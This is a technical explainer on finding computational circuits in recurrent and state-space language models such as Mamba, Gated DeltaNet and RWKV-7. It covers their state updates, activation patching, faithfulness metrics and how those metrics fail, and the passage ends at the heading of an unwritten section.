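# Finding computational circuits in recurrent and state-space language models

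## Recurrent language models and the idea of a circuit

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Much of the work on language models, which predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, aims to find circuits. A circuit is a small part of a network that is enough to reproduce the network's behaviour on one task, such as naming the right person at the end of a sentence. Researchers developed methods for finding circuits mostly on transformers, whose attention layers give each token direct access to all the tokens before it. Recurrent language models have no attention layers. They process text from left to right and carry information forward in a memory of fixed size, which raises the question of whether circuit methods work on them.

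*Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (Ensign and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) was an early attempt at an answer. Mamba is a state-space model (SSM), a recurrent model that updates its memory by a linear rule. It was a good test case because it was newer than most of the methods being tested and improved with size about as well as transformers do.

The question has become more pressing since then, because recurrent layers now make up a large part of some models that also use attention. Qwen3.5, a family of such hybrid models, has three recurrent layers, of a type called Gated DeltaNet, for every attention layer. *dQwen3.5* (2026) lists 18 recurrent and 6 attention layers for the 0.8-billion-parameter version, and 24 and 8 for the 9-billion version. The 27-billion version has 64 layers in the same pattern, according to Qwen's model card, so 48 of them are recurrent.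 A researcher who can trace only attention leaves those 48 layers unexplained. *The Key Handoff* (2026) and *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) both report that recurrent layers in hybrids help determine what the attention layers look up.

### A memory of fixed size

An attention layer stores a key vector and a value vector for every token it has read. When a new token arrives, the layer forms a query from it, compares the query with all the stored keys, and returns a mixture of the values whose keys match best. This cache grows by one entry per token. *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) describes attention as both effective and inefficient because it does not compress the context at all.

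A recurrent layer must compress the tokens it has processed into a state, a fixed number of values that it updates at each token and reads to produce its output. A write is what one token adds to the state, and a read is what a later token extracts from it. In mamba-370m, a Mamba model with 370 million parameters, each layer's state has 32,768 values whether the model has processed ten tokens or ten thousand. Danielle and Paulo point out in an introduction to the architecture on the forum LessWrong that the time needed to produce the next token also stays constant.

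The drawback of this saving is that a recurrent layer must select what to keep as it processes the text, usually before anything in the text has indicated what will matter. A transformer can instead search the whole text for the answer after a question arrives.

### One Mamba block, step by step

Mamba-370m is a stack of 48 identical blocks. Between them runs the residual stream, a vector of 1,024 numbers per token to which each block adds its output and from which all later blocks read. Danielle and Paulo go through the code of one block, which performs these operations in order:

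1. Input projection. The block normalises the residual vector and multiplies it by two weight matrices. This yields two vectors of 2,048 numbers, or channels. One goes on to the next step and the other waits for the gate in step 5.
2. Short convolution. Each channel takes a weighted sum of its own values at the current token and at the three tokens before it, with four learned weights per channel.
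3. Nonlinearity. A fixed function, SiLU, multiplies each number by its own sigmoid. Large positive numbers pass almost unchanged and large negative ones shrink towards zero.
4. Selective recurrence. The block updates its state with the result and reads an output from it.
5. Gate. The block applies SiLU to the vector that it set aside in step 1 and multiplies the output of the recurrence by it, channel by channel. A value near zero shuts a channel off for this token.
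6. Output projection. One more weight matrix brings the 2,048 channels back to 1,024 numbers.
7. Addition. The block adds these numbers to the residual stream.

Step 4 is the one that sets Mamba apart. For a single channel it consists of two equations:

h_t = A_t h_(t-1) + B_t x_t

y_t = C_t h_t

Here x_t is the channel's input at token t, h_t is its state (16 numbers in mamba-370m) and y_t is its output. A_t sets how much of the old state is kept, B_t sets how the input enters the state, and C_t sets how the block reads the state out. Each of the 2,048 channels runs its own copy of the recurrence, which gives the total of 2,048 × 16 = 32,768 numbers. The code also has a term, D x_t, that carries the current input to the output without going through the state.

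The subscripts on A, B and C show that these coefficients can change from token to token. Earlier state-space models used the same coefficients for every token, but Mamba computes them from the current input and calls them selection parameters. They depend largely on a step size Δ_t, which the block computes for each channel. The step size enters A_t as exp(-Δ_t a), where a is a learned positive decay rate, and it also multiplies the write. For a state entry with a decay rate of 1, a step size of 0.01 keeps 99% of the old content and writes almost nothing. If the step size stays at 0.01, about 37% of the content remains after a hundred tokens. A step size of 3 keeps 5% and writes the new input strongly. The block can therefore leave its state nearly unchanged at a filler word and overwrite old content at a name.

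Gu and Dao tested how much selection contributes with a synthetic task, Selective Copying, in which a model must reproduce certain tokens scattered at random distances among irrelevant ones. A network with fixed coefficients and no gate reached 18.3% accuracy, and making the coefficients input-dependent raised this to 97.0%. Inside the full Mamba block, the same change raised accuracy from 56.4% to 99.8%, so the gate alone does not solve the task. Once the coefficients are known, the state update is linear, so researchers can unroll the recurrence into contributions from single tokens. But the coefficients themselves depend nonlinearly on the text, which complicates circuit analysis.

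### What the main families write

Later recurrent models store their state as a matrix S, described in the terms used for attention. The model computes a key k and a value v from each token and writes their outer product v kᵀ to the state. This is a rank-1 matrix whose entry in row i and column j is v_i k_j. To read from the state, the model multiplies S by the query q of a later token. If the state is a plain sum of writes, the result is the sum of all stored values, each weighted by how well its key matches the query. Model families differ mainly in how they forget and whether they erase old content before writing.

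| Model | Update at token t | What it removes first |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba | h_t = A_t h_(t-1) + B_t x_t, per channel | A separate fraction of every number in the state |
| Mamba-2 | S_t = α_t S_(t-1) + v_t k_tᵀ | The same fraction of everything in a head |
| Gated DeltaNet | S_t = α_t S_(t-1) (I - β_t k_t k_tᵀ) + β_t v_t k_tᵀ | The same fraction of everything, and part of what lies under the current key |
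| RWKV-7 | S_t = S_(t-1) (diag(w_t) - κ_t (a_t ⊙ κ_t)ᵀ) + v_t k_tᵀ | A separate fraction per key channel, and part of what lies under a removal key κ_t |

*Transformers are SSMs* (Dao and Gu, 2024) introduced Mamba-2, which uses a single decay number for each head, a group of typically 64 or 128 channels. This makes training much faster but gives up a little flexibility, because the model has to forget everything in a head at the same rate.

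*Gated Delta Networks* (Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh, 2024) introduces Gated DeltaNet, which combines Mamba-2's decay with the delta rule, an old error-correcting rule from signal processing. The delta rule lets the layer forget a single stored value. The layer looks up the value that the state currently holds under the new key, subtracts a share β_t of it, and then adds one rank-1 matrix per token and head. Suppose a text says that Anna lives in Rome and later that she has moved to Oslo, and both sentences produce the same key for Anna's home. Mamba-2's state would then hold the sum of a decayed "Rome" and a new "Oslo", whereas Gated DeltaNet with β_t = 1 would replace "Rome" with "Oslo".

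Yang and colleagues tested how this difference affects performance by training models of 1.3 billion parameters and having them find a number hidden in a long text. At 4,000 tokens, Gated DeltaNet found it in 92.2% of cases, Mamba-2 in 56.2%, and DeltaNet, which has the delta rule but no decay, in 18.6%. Gated DeltaNet's success rate fell to 29.6% at 8,000 tokens, so the better rule lets a model retrieve information from longer texts, but there is still a limit.

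*RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) goes further by letting the model erase under one key and write under another, and by varying both the decay and the erasing strength from channel to channel. A token can therefore change the state along two directions at once.

*Gated DeltaNet-2* (Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz, 2026) distinguishes models that add each write to a decayed state, such as Mamba-2, from models that write a correction, the new value minus the one already stored. If a researcher deletes an early write in Mamba-2, later writes in the same layer stay the same, but in Gated DeltaNet they change because each correction depends on what the state contained.

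### Two tasks

Circuit studies need a task with a clear right answer, and two tasks recur throughout this literature. The first is indirect object identification (IOI), which Ensign and Garriga-Alonso adopted from earlier research on transformers. One of their prompts is "Friends Isaac, Lucas and Lauren went to the office ...". The right continuation is "Lucas", the only name that isn't repeated. The model has to keep track of three names and detect which are repeated. If the second sentence instead opens with "Lauren and Lucas", the right continuation becomes "Isaac". Most of the interventions described below use pairs of prompts like these.

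Induction is the second task. The text contains A followed by B, and when A appears again, the model should predict B. In Gu and Dao's example, a model that has read "Harry Potter" should predict "Potter" the next time it reads "Harry". An attention layer can solve this by looking back to the place that followed the first "Harry". A recurrent layer has to store the link between the two words when it first reads them, even though "Harry" may never appear again. The short convolution could help by making "Harry" available at the position of "Potter", where a single write can link the two.

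Recurrent models can learn the behaviour. Gu and Dao trained two-layer models on sequences of 256 tokens with a vocabulary of 16 symbols, then tested them on longer sequences. Mamba was still perfectly accurate at about a million tokens, while no other model in the comparison stayed accurate beyond twice the training length. However, a vocabulary of 16 symbols is far simpler than natural language, and perfect accuracy doesn't show which parts of the network produce the behaviour, which is what a circuit is supposed to identify.

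### Circuits and how to look for them

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso define the search for a circuit in terms of a task, a score for how well the model does on it, and a graph that represents the model's computation. The aim is to find the smallest part of the graph that still achieves a high enough score, ideally with an explanation of what each piece contributes.

The nodes of the graph are components of the model. In a coarse graph of mamba-370m, each node is a whole block, while in a finer graph a node might be the convolution inside a block. The edges are the paths by which one node's output reaches another. Since the residual stream is a sum, every block receives the output of each earlier block as a separate term, so the coarse graph has an edge from each block to every later one. Together with the embedding that starts the stream and the output that ends it, the 48 blocks give the coarse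 graph 50 nodes and 1,225 edges. A circuit for IOI might consist of five blocks and a dozen of these edges.

The basic experiment is activation patching. A researcher runs the model on two prompts, replaces one internal activation in the first run with its counterpart from the second, and measures how the output changes. In the IOI pair, one could insert block 20's output at the last token of the "Lauren and Lucas" prompt into the run on the original prompt, and see whether the model's output moves from "Lucas" towards "Isaac". Patching an edge is more selective. To patch the edge from block 10 to block 20, the researcher subtracts block 10's original output from block 20's input and adds block 10's output on the changed prompt. All other blocks still receive block 10's original output.

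Ablation asks what happens when a component's contribution is missing, and there are three common ways to take it out:

- Zero ablation sets the contribution to zero, so that block 20, for instance, adds nothing to the residual stream.
- Mean ablation substitutes an average over many inputs. Block 20 then still adds whatever is common to all IOI prompts, but nothing about the particular names.
- Resample ablation substitutes the value from a changed prompt, so that block 20 behaves as if the second sentence had begun "Lauren and Lucas". It is activation patching put to the purpose of removing information.

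The choice of ablation affects the result. Replacing a component's output with zeros or an average can put the network in a state that never occurs on real text. A drop in performance may then be due to the unusual input and be weak evidence about the component. Resample ablation mostly avoids this problem, but it removes only the information that differs between the two prompts. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso caution that it leaves intact any exchange between tokens that occurs on both prompts. This is one reason why a circuit's faithfulness, the share of performance that remains after ablating everything outside the circuit, has to be interpreted together with the type of ablation.

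Testing edges one at a time is slow because each test takes a full run of the model. Attribution patching instead estimates each edge's effect by multiplying the change that a patch would make by the gradient, the rate at which the score responds to small changes at that point. This gives approximate effects for all 1,225 edges in a few runs.

Blocks and convolutions are large units, and a single block may take part in many unrelated tasks. Researchers therefore also look for features, which are directions or patterns in the activations that can serve as smaller nodes. For example, a feature might be a direction along which the residual stream is strong whenever the current token is a first name. The usual tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that learns to rebuild an activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. A common variant, which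 *WriteSAE* (Young, 2026) also uses, keeps only a fixed number of the strongest entries. Given the vector at the word "Lucas", an SAE might return one entry for male first names and another for items in a list.

An SAE describes what an activation contains at one point in the model. A transcoder learns to predict a layer's output from its input, again through a few active features, so it can replace the layer's computation. For example, one of its features might respond to a repeated name in the input and lower the score of that name in the output. With transcoders in place of layers, a researcher can draw a circuit whose nodes are features and whose edges run from one feature to the next.

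### What recurrence changes

None of these definitions refers to attention, and most of the operations apply unchanged to a recurrent model. The difficulties come from how the blocks work internally.

In a transformer, attention layers move information between tokens (token mixing), and separate feed-forward layers transform each token's vector in place (channel mixing). If a feed-forward layer matters for a task, a researcher therefore knows that the layer itself brought in nothing from other tokens. Gu and Dao merged the two functions into a single block in Mamba to simplify the architecture. Ablating a Mamba block removes both, so a researcher cannot tell from the drop in performance which one the task required. The merger is also a problem for transcoders, because a transcoder that receives only the block's input at the current token cannot fully predict an output that also depends on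 earlier tokens. These problems are smaller in other recurrent models. Qwen3.5 has a separate feed-forward layer after every recurrent or attention layer. RWKV-7 also has a separate feed-forward layer, but it first blends each token's vector with the preceding token's, so it does not work purely in place.

Information in a Mamba block can also move between tokens by two routes, the convolution and the state. The convolution reaches back only three tokens, but its reach adds up across blocks, so six successive blocks cover 18 tokens, roughly the length of the IOI prompt about Isaac, Lucas and Lauren. In a short prompt, information about the names could in principle reach the end without passing through any recurrent state, and a study of the state alone would miss it. Separating the two routes takes some care because the convolution comes before the state, so corrupting the convolution's input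 also corrupts the state, as Ensign and Garriga-Alonso note. Gated DeltaNet raises the same problem. Its standard version applies a short convolution to queries, keys and values, according to *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026), and *ArchSpace* (2026) gives the convolution's width in Qwen3.5 as four tokens.

The largest difference is that all past tokens share one state. An attention cache stores the key and value of "Lucas" in their own slot, so a researcher can delete or swap them without changing the entries for other tokens. After a hundred tokens, a recurrent state is the sum of a hundred writes that have faded to different degrees. Patching the whole state replaces everything the layer has retained from the text so far. Patching a single write is more precise but requires working with the particular model's update rule. An ordinary SAE is of limited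 help because, as Young observes, its dictionary consists of vectors, while the write is a matrix.

Sharing also leads to interference. Yang and colleagues point out that the number of keys a state can keep perfectly apart cannot exceed the keys' dimension, which is 128 in Qwen3.5's recurrent heads. Peng and colleagues tested small two-layer versions of RWKV-7 on recalling 256 key-value pairs from a sequence of 2,048 tokens. With a state of 8,192 numbers, the model recalled 72.93% of the pairs, and with 65,536 numbers it recalled more than 99%. When space is short, traces of different tokens overlap, so a pattern in the state need not belong to any one token. A researcher who detects "Lucas" in the state of some block still has to show which token wrote it and whether any later token reads it.

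## How a proposed circuit is tested

A list of components and edges is only a hypothesis about how a model performs a task. To test it, a researcher ablates everything outside the proposed circuit and measures how well the model still performs the task. Most studies measure this with the logit difference. A logit is the score a model gives each possible next token before it turns the scores into probabilities. On the prompt about Isaac, Lucas and Lauren, the logit difference is the logit of "Lucas" minus the logit of "Isaac", so a positive value means the correct name has the higher score.

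### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Faithfulness compares the logit difference m in three conditions:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) - m(all ablated)) / (m(full model) - m(all ablated))

Suppose the full model scores 3.0, the model with everything ablated scores 0.2, and the circuit scores 2.6. The circuit's faithfulness is then (2.6 - 0.2) / (3.0 - 0.2) = 0.86. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses this formula because the results are easy to interpret. A faithfulness of 0 means the circuit does no better than the fully ablated model, and 1 means it matches the full model.

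A circuit's faithfulness score can exceed 1 if the full model contains parts that work against the right answer and the circuit omits them. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a faithfulness of 3.48 for a circuit in the small transformer Pythia-70m and 0.07 for one in a Gemma model. Neither circuit accounts well for its model's behavior.

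A faithfulness score also means little without the circuit's size, since a circuit that contains the whole model scores 1. Mueller and colleagues therefore use each method to build circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them, and plot faithfulness against size. The area between this curve and the line at 1 is the circuit-model distance, for which 0 is best. They also report the area under the curve, for which higher is better and indicates that the method finds parts that help the model.

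Patching experiments often report a related score, the normalised logit difference:

(m(patched) - m(changed prompt)) / (m(original prompt) - m(changed prompt))

If the model scores 3.0 on the original prompt and -2.6 on the changed one, and a patch brings it to 0.2, the result is 2.8 / 5.6 = 0.5, meaning the patch moved the model half the distance between the two behaviours. When a researcher ablates with values from the changed prompt, the fully ablated model behaves exactly as it does on that prompt, so this score equals faithfulness. With zero or mean ablation, the two measures have different zero points, so readers can't compare them directly.

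A faithful circuit can still leave out something that the model uses. Suppose that blocks 12 and 20 can each deliver "Lucas" on their own. A circuit with only block 20 may be faithful, but if the researcher removes block 20 from both the circuit and the full model, the circuit fails while the full model still delivers "Lucas" through block 12. Completeness requires the circuit and the full model to respond alike whenever the same parts of the circuit are removed from both. Minimality requires that the circuit contain nothing superfluous. In the usual formal version, each component must affect the result once some set of other components in the circuit has been removed. Both blocks can therefore stay in the circuit, because each matters once the other is removed.

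Wang and colleagues introduced all three criteria in 2023 for the IOI circuit in GPT-2, a small transformer. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* notes that completeness and minimality require a search over possible circuits. A circuit of 20 components has more than a million subsets, so in practice researchers check a sample. *An Evaluation of Circuit Evaluation Metrics*, a post on LessWrong, warns that the formal versions of these criteria can give counterintuitive results. For instance, a component can pass the minimality test even if it matters only after the researcher has removed other components from the circuit.

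### Controls

Showing that a part matters is easier than showing that it suffices. If ablating block 20 lowers the logit difference from 3.0 to 0.5, block 20 matters. But keeping block 20 and ablating the other 47 blocks might leave a difference of only 0.2, because block 20 depends on what earlier blocks compute. Ablating components one at a time therefore identifies candidates for a circuit but doesn't show that together they perform the task. In the redundant pair above, by contrast, block 20 is sufficient but not necessary.

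*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) distinguishes these tests by what the researcher replaces. Ablating the circuit should destroy performance, and ablating everything else should preserve it. A researcher can also run the model on the changed prompt and restore the circuit's original activations, which should bring back the right answer. An incomplete circuit can pass this last test because the rest of the model is still running, so the restored signal can travel along edges outside the circuit.

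A circuit may also fit quirks of the prompts used to find it, so tests use held-out prompts. Mueller and colleagues generated 40,000 IOI prompts and kept a private test set with names and objects that appear in neither the public training set nor the public test set.

Random circuits of the same size provide a baseline. Mueller and colleagues made them by giving every edge a random importance and keeping the top-ranked edges. On IOI in GPT-2, random circuits had a circuit-model distance of 0.75, compared with 0.03 for edge attribution patching. Comparing a method with this baseline can also show that it fails. On IOI in Llama-3.1 8B, information flow routes, which looks for similar vectors and makes no interventions, had a distance of 0.83, compared with 0.74 for random circuits.

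### Scores that depend on the ablation

In 2024, Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier circuit studies and found that no two used the same procedure. The studies differed in whether they ablated nodes, edges or whole paths, in the replacement values, and in whether they intervened at every token or only at some. To see how much this matters, Miller and colleagues retested Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit. The original study had reported that the circuit recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference, using mean ablation of nodes at specified tokens. (This percentage is a plain ratio and does not subtract the fully ablated score.)

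When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, the median rose to well over 100%. Ablating at every token lowered the scores. Resample ablation also gave lower scores than mean ablation, although the difference was not statistically significant for edges. The forum version of *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* notes that computing the ablation mean over about four prompts reproduces the 87%, while larger sets give higher scores.

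Scores also varied widely between prompts, which the average did not show. A few prompts scored tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the full model's logit difference is close to zero. A circuit that overshoots on some prompts and undershoots on others can look faithful on average even if it matches the model on few of them.

Miller and colleagues argue that the ablation method is part of the definition of the task. Their example is a tiny transformer that outputs, at each position, the share of earlier characters that are "x". Tracr compiled this program directly into the model's weights, so its workings are known. One edge in the model carries only the position of each token. Zero ablation destroys that information, so the edge belongs to the circuit. Resample ablation preserves it because positions are the same on every prompt, so the edge looks unnecessary. An earlier study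 tested three automatic search methods that used resample ablation but compared their results with the zero-ablation circuit, so the methods appeared to make mistakes. All three perfectly recovered the resample-ablation circuit.

The choice of changed prompt also affects which task is tested. Mueller and colleagues note that if a researcher replaces a name in an IOI prompt with a random one, the task becomes choosing the right name over a random name.

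### Errors in gradient estimates

Attribution patching estimates a patch's effect linearly, from the gradient at a single point. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of its error to nonlinear operations downstream of the patched component. The largest term missing from the estimate is ½ δᵀHδ, where δ is the change that the patch makes and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the score. Computing this term takes two backward passes. If the linear estimate is 2.0 and the missing term is -0.8, the corrected estimate is 1.2.

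The size of the missing term relative to the first estimate, here 0.4, is used as a reliability score. In Pythia-410M, Zhang and Wang flagged every estimate with a score above 0.3. This caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half. However, it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of the flagged estimates were that far off. The score is therefore more useful for choosing which estimates to check than for rejecting them outright.

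The table gives Zhang and Wang's errors for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The five-step version divides the patch into five smaller changes and corrects each one.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 |
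| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.71 | 43.16 | 40.66 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.19 | 50.50 | 48.69 |

In Pythia-410M, the patch was so large that a single correction overshot and doubled the error. On factual recall, even five steps left errors of 40% or more. Such errors can change which components a researcher includes in a circuit. One GPT-2 attention head that detects repeated names ranked 7th by its true effect on indirect object identification (IOI). Attribution patching underestimated that effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked the head 27th. The correction moved it to 12th.

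Measuring every effect exactly does not guarantee a good circuit. On IOI in Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Mueller and colleagues found that exact patching of each edge gave a worse circuit-model distance (0.49) than EAP-IG (0.02), a version of attribution patching that averages gradients over several points. They used fewer prompts for exact patching because it is slow, which may explain part of the gap. Exact patching also tests each edge alone, and the effects of single edges don't always predict the effect of removing many at once.

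A proposed circuit that closely matches a known one still needs to be tested. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) found that ordinary edge attribution patching and EAP-IG both produced circuits that shared most of their nodes with earlier ones, but the EAP-IG circuits were more faithful. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which covers a competition based on MIB, reports that more recent progress has come partly from combining methods and from discarding components whose effects are unstable.

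### A good score and a better circuit

Search methods keep whichever circuit scores best, so it matters whether a higher score identifies the better circuit. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested this on pairs of circuits with the same size. They measured faithfulness by how closely a circuit's output probabilities matched the full model's. They then checked how often each circuit gave the full model's answer on 100 held-out prompts, and called the circuit that did so more often the better one. (For one task, comparing years, they counted correct answers instead.)

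On four tasks in pretrained transformers, all tested with resample ablation, the worse circuit scored better on faithfulness in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the search method. Most of these errors were small, lowering agreement by one or two percentage points on average. Geng and colleagues also made pairs by swapping components in and out of published circuits. On the year-comparison task, ranking by faithfulness put 4.4% of these pairs in the wrong order under resample ablation and 53.4% under zero ablation, where the higher-ranked circuit was on average 25.5 points worse.

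Geng and colleagues argue that ablation changes the circuit's inputs as well as removing the rest of the model. The remaining components then receive unfamiliar signals, and the score partly measures how well they tolerate them. To test this, the researchers took 100 misranked pairs and restored the original signals at some of the ablated connections. In 96 pairs, they found a set of connections that reversed the preference on held-out prompts too. They tried up to 50 sets per pair, which makes a success easier to find, and the restored signals may contain information that the circuit would not have computed. The experiment still supports their explanation, because the circuits themselves stayed the same.

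Geng and colleagues acknowledge that their test measures only behaviour, so a circuit could produce all of the model's answers by a different mechanism. Some published circuits fail even the behavioural test. One circuit for completing the documentation of Python functions gave the full model's answer on only 34% of held-out prompts.

### Circuits that depend on the prompts

A search that averages over a set of prompts returns one circuit, even if the model handles those prompts in several ways. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) demonstrated this in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* by mixing addition problems with prompts that ask which object is in which box. In Llama-3.1-8B, the circuit for addition had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and -0.17 on boxes. The circuit for boxes scored 0.60 on boxes and 0.12 on addition. A circuit found on an equal mixture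 scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. That circuit joins two mechanisms, which can be seen from its edges but not from its scores. It shared 15% of its edges only with the addition circuit, 55% only with the box circuit, and 28% with both.

Rai and colleagues then varied the wording, length or subject of prompts within a single task and tested whether the circuit for one variant also worked on another. Each circuit contained 5% of the model's edges. Across three transformers and 136 pairs of variants, circuits transferred in both directions for 43 pairs, in one direction for 86 and in neither for 7. In the worst example they describe, a circuit for retrieving the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own prompts and 0.27 on prompts that required the eighth.

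Only 3 of 21 IOI pairs transferred both ways in this test, so a circuit for prompts with three names may fail on prompts with two. These results don't establish that every failed transfer reflects a separate mechanism. Pairs that failed in both directions still shared a median of 45% of their combined edges, compared with 54% for pairs that transferred both ways. A cutoff at 5% of edges may also drop connections that one variant needs only slightly more than another.

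### Models with a known circuit

The most direct way to check a search method is to run it on a model whose circuit is already known. Tracr models have known circuits, but most of their weights are zero and they look little like trained networks. For *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) therefore trained 86 small transformers to implement chosen circuits, 85 from Tracr programs and one from a simplified IOI circuit. During training, they replaced a component's activations on one input with its activations on another. If the component belonged to the circuit, the output had to change as the chosen program specified. If it didn't, the output had to stay the same, which prevents the network from doing part of the computation outside the circuit. In the 16 main models, both kinds of swap gave the required result on every validation example.

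Gupta and colleagues used these 16 models to compare search methods. Testing edges one after another did clearly better than learning which nodes to keep. Ordinary edge attribution patching did poorly, while the version with averaged gradients was competitive.

Mueller and colleagues included one such IOI transformer in MIB, alongside four pretrained transformers. They measured how often a method ranks an edge from the known true circuit above an edge from outside it; guessing gives about 0.5. The best version of attribution patching scored 0.81. Exact patching of single edges scored 0.28, below the 0.44 for randomly assigned scores. This confirms that ranking edges by their exact effects can be misleading.

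A second part of MIB tests features by swapping them between prompts and checking whether the output changes as a hypothesis predicts. One hypothesis was that certain features in Gemma-2 2B hold the answer to a multiple-choice science question. Swapping selected SAE features changed the output as predicted in 70% of cases on average across layers, compared with 82% for selected neurons and 88% for directions trained specifically for the hypothesis. This result gives no reason to assume that SAE features are the model's own units of computation, though they may still be easier to interpret.

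*Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) comes closest to the problem of recurrent state, because its test concerns information that a model must update over time. X trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a process with four hidden states, each of which tends to emit certain symbols. He grouped the models' activations into four clusters and checked whether the transitions between clusters matched the true transition probabilities between hidden states.

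When the symbols made the hidden state easy to guess, the trained model's error was 0.114, and shuffling the cluster labels raised it to 0.379. An untrained transformer reached 0.120, however, so the structure was already available from the inputs and the architecture, and finding it was little evidence of what the model had learned. With more ambiguous symbols, the trained model's error was 0.221, against 0.271 for the untrained one. With the most ambiguous symbols, the clusters did no better than random labels.

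None of these benchmarks includes a recurrent language model, and the studies of misranking, gradient errors and prompt choice also used only transformers. The findings of those studies are good reasons for caution with Mamba or Gated DeltaNet, but the error rates may differ in these models. InterpBench's training procedure does not require attention, so a recurrent counterpart seems feasible, although Tracr compiles programs only into transformers.

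### Three hazards of recurrence

Recurrence adds three complications, which follow from the update equations of the layers.

A patch at one token persists in the state. Suppose a researcher raises one number in a Mamba state by 1.0, and the layer retains 90% of that number at each step. Ten tokens later, 0.35 of the change remains, or 0.90 if the layer retains 99%. The patch can affect the output at every token in between. These outputs also feed later blocks, where they can change the selection parameters. In a transformer, by contrast, the researcher can restore the original cache entry.

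How long a patch lasts depends on the text and the model. In Gated DeltaNet, a later token with the same key can erase the patched content at once. A researcher testing the effect of a change at a single token should therefore specify where the patch enters. Patching a block's output at "Lucas" doesn't change that block's state, though it can still change the states of later blocks. Patching the state changes what the block can read from then on. To separate the immediate effect from the lasting one, a researcher can repeat the experiment and restore the original state after one token.

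The second complication is that corrupting the short convolution's input also corrupts the recurrence after it. In Mamba, a change at one token alters the convolution's output at that token and the next three. The block writes all four altered values to its state and also computes the selection parameters from them, so one can't tell from a drop in performance whether the task needed the convolution or the long-range memory. To isolate the convolution at the last token, one can corrupt only the three earlier inputs that the filter receives there and keep the preceding token's state from the original run.

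Finally, patching may put the model in a state that no text would produce, for example when a researcher deletes one write or averages the states from many prompts. Small errors can also build up. If mean ablation shifts every write by the same small amount and the layer retains 99% of its state at each step, the shift in the state grows towards 100 times the shift in a single write. Mamba starts every text from a zero state, but zeroing one layer's state in the middle of a text leaves that layer with no memory while the other layers keep theirs.

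Replacing the whole state with one from another real prompt avoids impossible states within the layer, but the combination of the inserted state with activations in the rest of the model may still be new. Evidence from transformers suggests this matters. Half of the misrankings that Geng and colleagues investigated arose with activations from real prompts, and restoring some original signals reversed 49 of those 50. Abdullah X likewise cautions that a cluster average can fall where real activations are rare. As a control, which would also suit recurrent states, he swapped in real activations from other sequences, some from the same cluster and some from a different one. When the hidden states were easy to guess, a swap within a cluster changed the output by 0.009 and a swap between clusters changed it by 0.236. To test a claim that a Mamba state holds the name "Lucas", the equivalent control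 would insert the state from another prompt that calls for "Lucas". A large change in the output would mean that the intervention had disturbed something other than the name.

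## Tracing influence through the recurrence

Patching and ablation measure influence by rerunning the model with something changed. In a recurrent layer, one can calculate some of this influence from a single run, because the output at each token is the sum of contributions from that token and each earlier one. How much this sum explains depends on how one handles the nonlinear parts of the block (the selection parameters, the SiLU functions and the gate).

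### The unrolled recurrence

Take one Mamba channel that starts from an empty state. After the first token, the state is B_1 x_1. The second token scales this by A_2 and adds its own write, which gives A_2 B_1 x_1 + B_2 x_2. Continuing up to token t and reading the result with C_t gives

y_t = sum over s ≤ t of C_t (A_t A_(t-1) ... A_(s+1)) B_s x_s

The factor in front of x_s is the weight of token s in the output at t. The product of retention factors starts at s+1 because A_s scales only what the state held before token s arrived, not what token s adds.

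*The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* (Ali, Zimerman and Wolf, 2025) arranges these weights in a matrix with a row for each output position and a column for each input position, the same shape as a transformer head's attention matrix. Entries above the diagonal are zero because a token cannot affect earlier outputs. C_t acts like a query and B_s, scaled by the step size, like a key. Each weight also includes the product of the retention factors between the two positions, which has no counterpart in ordinary attention. Mamba lacks the softmax that makes attention weights positive and forces each row to sum to one, so its weights can be negative and a row can have any total.

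There are also far more of these matrices, because every channel has its own, and each is a sum of one matrix per state entry. In mamba-370m, 48 blocks with 2,048 channels each give 98,304 matrices, or about 1.6 million before summing over the 16 state entries. Matrices in the same block share a pattern because all the block's channels use the same B and C before the step size scales the write. To get one map per layer, Ali and colleagues average over channels, which can make positive and negative weights cancel.

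They also compared individual maps from Mamba-130M with maps from Pythia-160M, a transformer of similar size. The maps looked alike, and in both models the deeper layers linked more distant tokens. However, the plots show the absolute values of Mamba's weights, rescaled for display, so they don't show which weights are negative. The similarity suggests that the layers route information in comparable ways but doesn't prove it.

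The unrolled sum is exact for one layer on one text, with the coefficients the model computed on that text. Researchers can unroll other recurrent models the same way. In Gated DeltaNet, each token's factor is the matrix α_t (I - β_t k_t k_tᵀ), so the order of multiplication matters. The same algebra leads to a formula for how a single write changes the logits.

### What frozen coefficients miss

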